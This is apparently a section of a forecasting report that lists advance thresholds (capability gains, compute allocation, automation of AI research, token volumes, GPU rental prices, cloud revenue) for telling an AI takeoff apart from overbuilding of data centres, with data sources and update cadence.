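Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The thresholds below are judgements, and crossing one should prompt a new calculation rather than settle the question.

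| Threshold | Points towards | Where to find the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index rises 15 points in six months without a matching jump in training compute | Takeoff | Epoch AI's index and compute estimates |
| A lab spends under 20% of its computing budget on customers who still want more | Takeoff | Anthropic's company filings |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Takeoff | Labs' own reports |
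| API tokens more than double in each of two quarters, with higher spending per task | Takeoff | Alphabet's earnings calls; cloud companies' results |
| H100 rents halve in a year while new sites open on schedule | Overbuilding | Silicon Data's daily index; Epoch AI's satellite data |
| Cloud revenue growth drops below 30% while rents fall | Overbuilding | Synergy's quarterly estimates |
| One of the big four cuts a yearly budget by over 20%, and late deliveries or accounting don't explain it | Overbuilding | Quarterly results |

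The research threshold comes from Sarma and colleagues. They say planners should revise any scenario in which very capable AI is still far away if the threshold is passed, or if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable, because a task that Claude leads may still need a good deal of human work.

The token threshold also needs price data. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily average price per million tokens across many providers, which helps show whether customers are spending more or just using cheaper tokens.

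Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Most company figures come out quarterly, so the data allow a full update about four times a year, with a check on rents every week or two. A quarter with no takeoff threshold crossed should lower the probability only slightly, because a lab could keep both its best model and its use of chips secret for that long.
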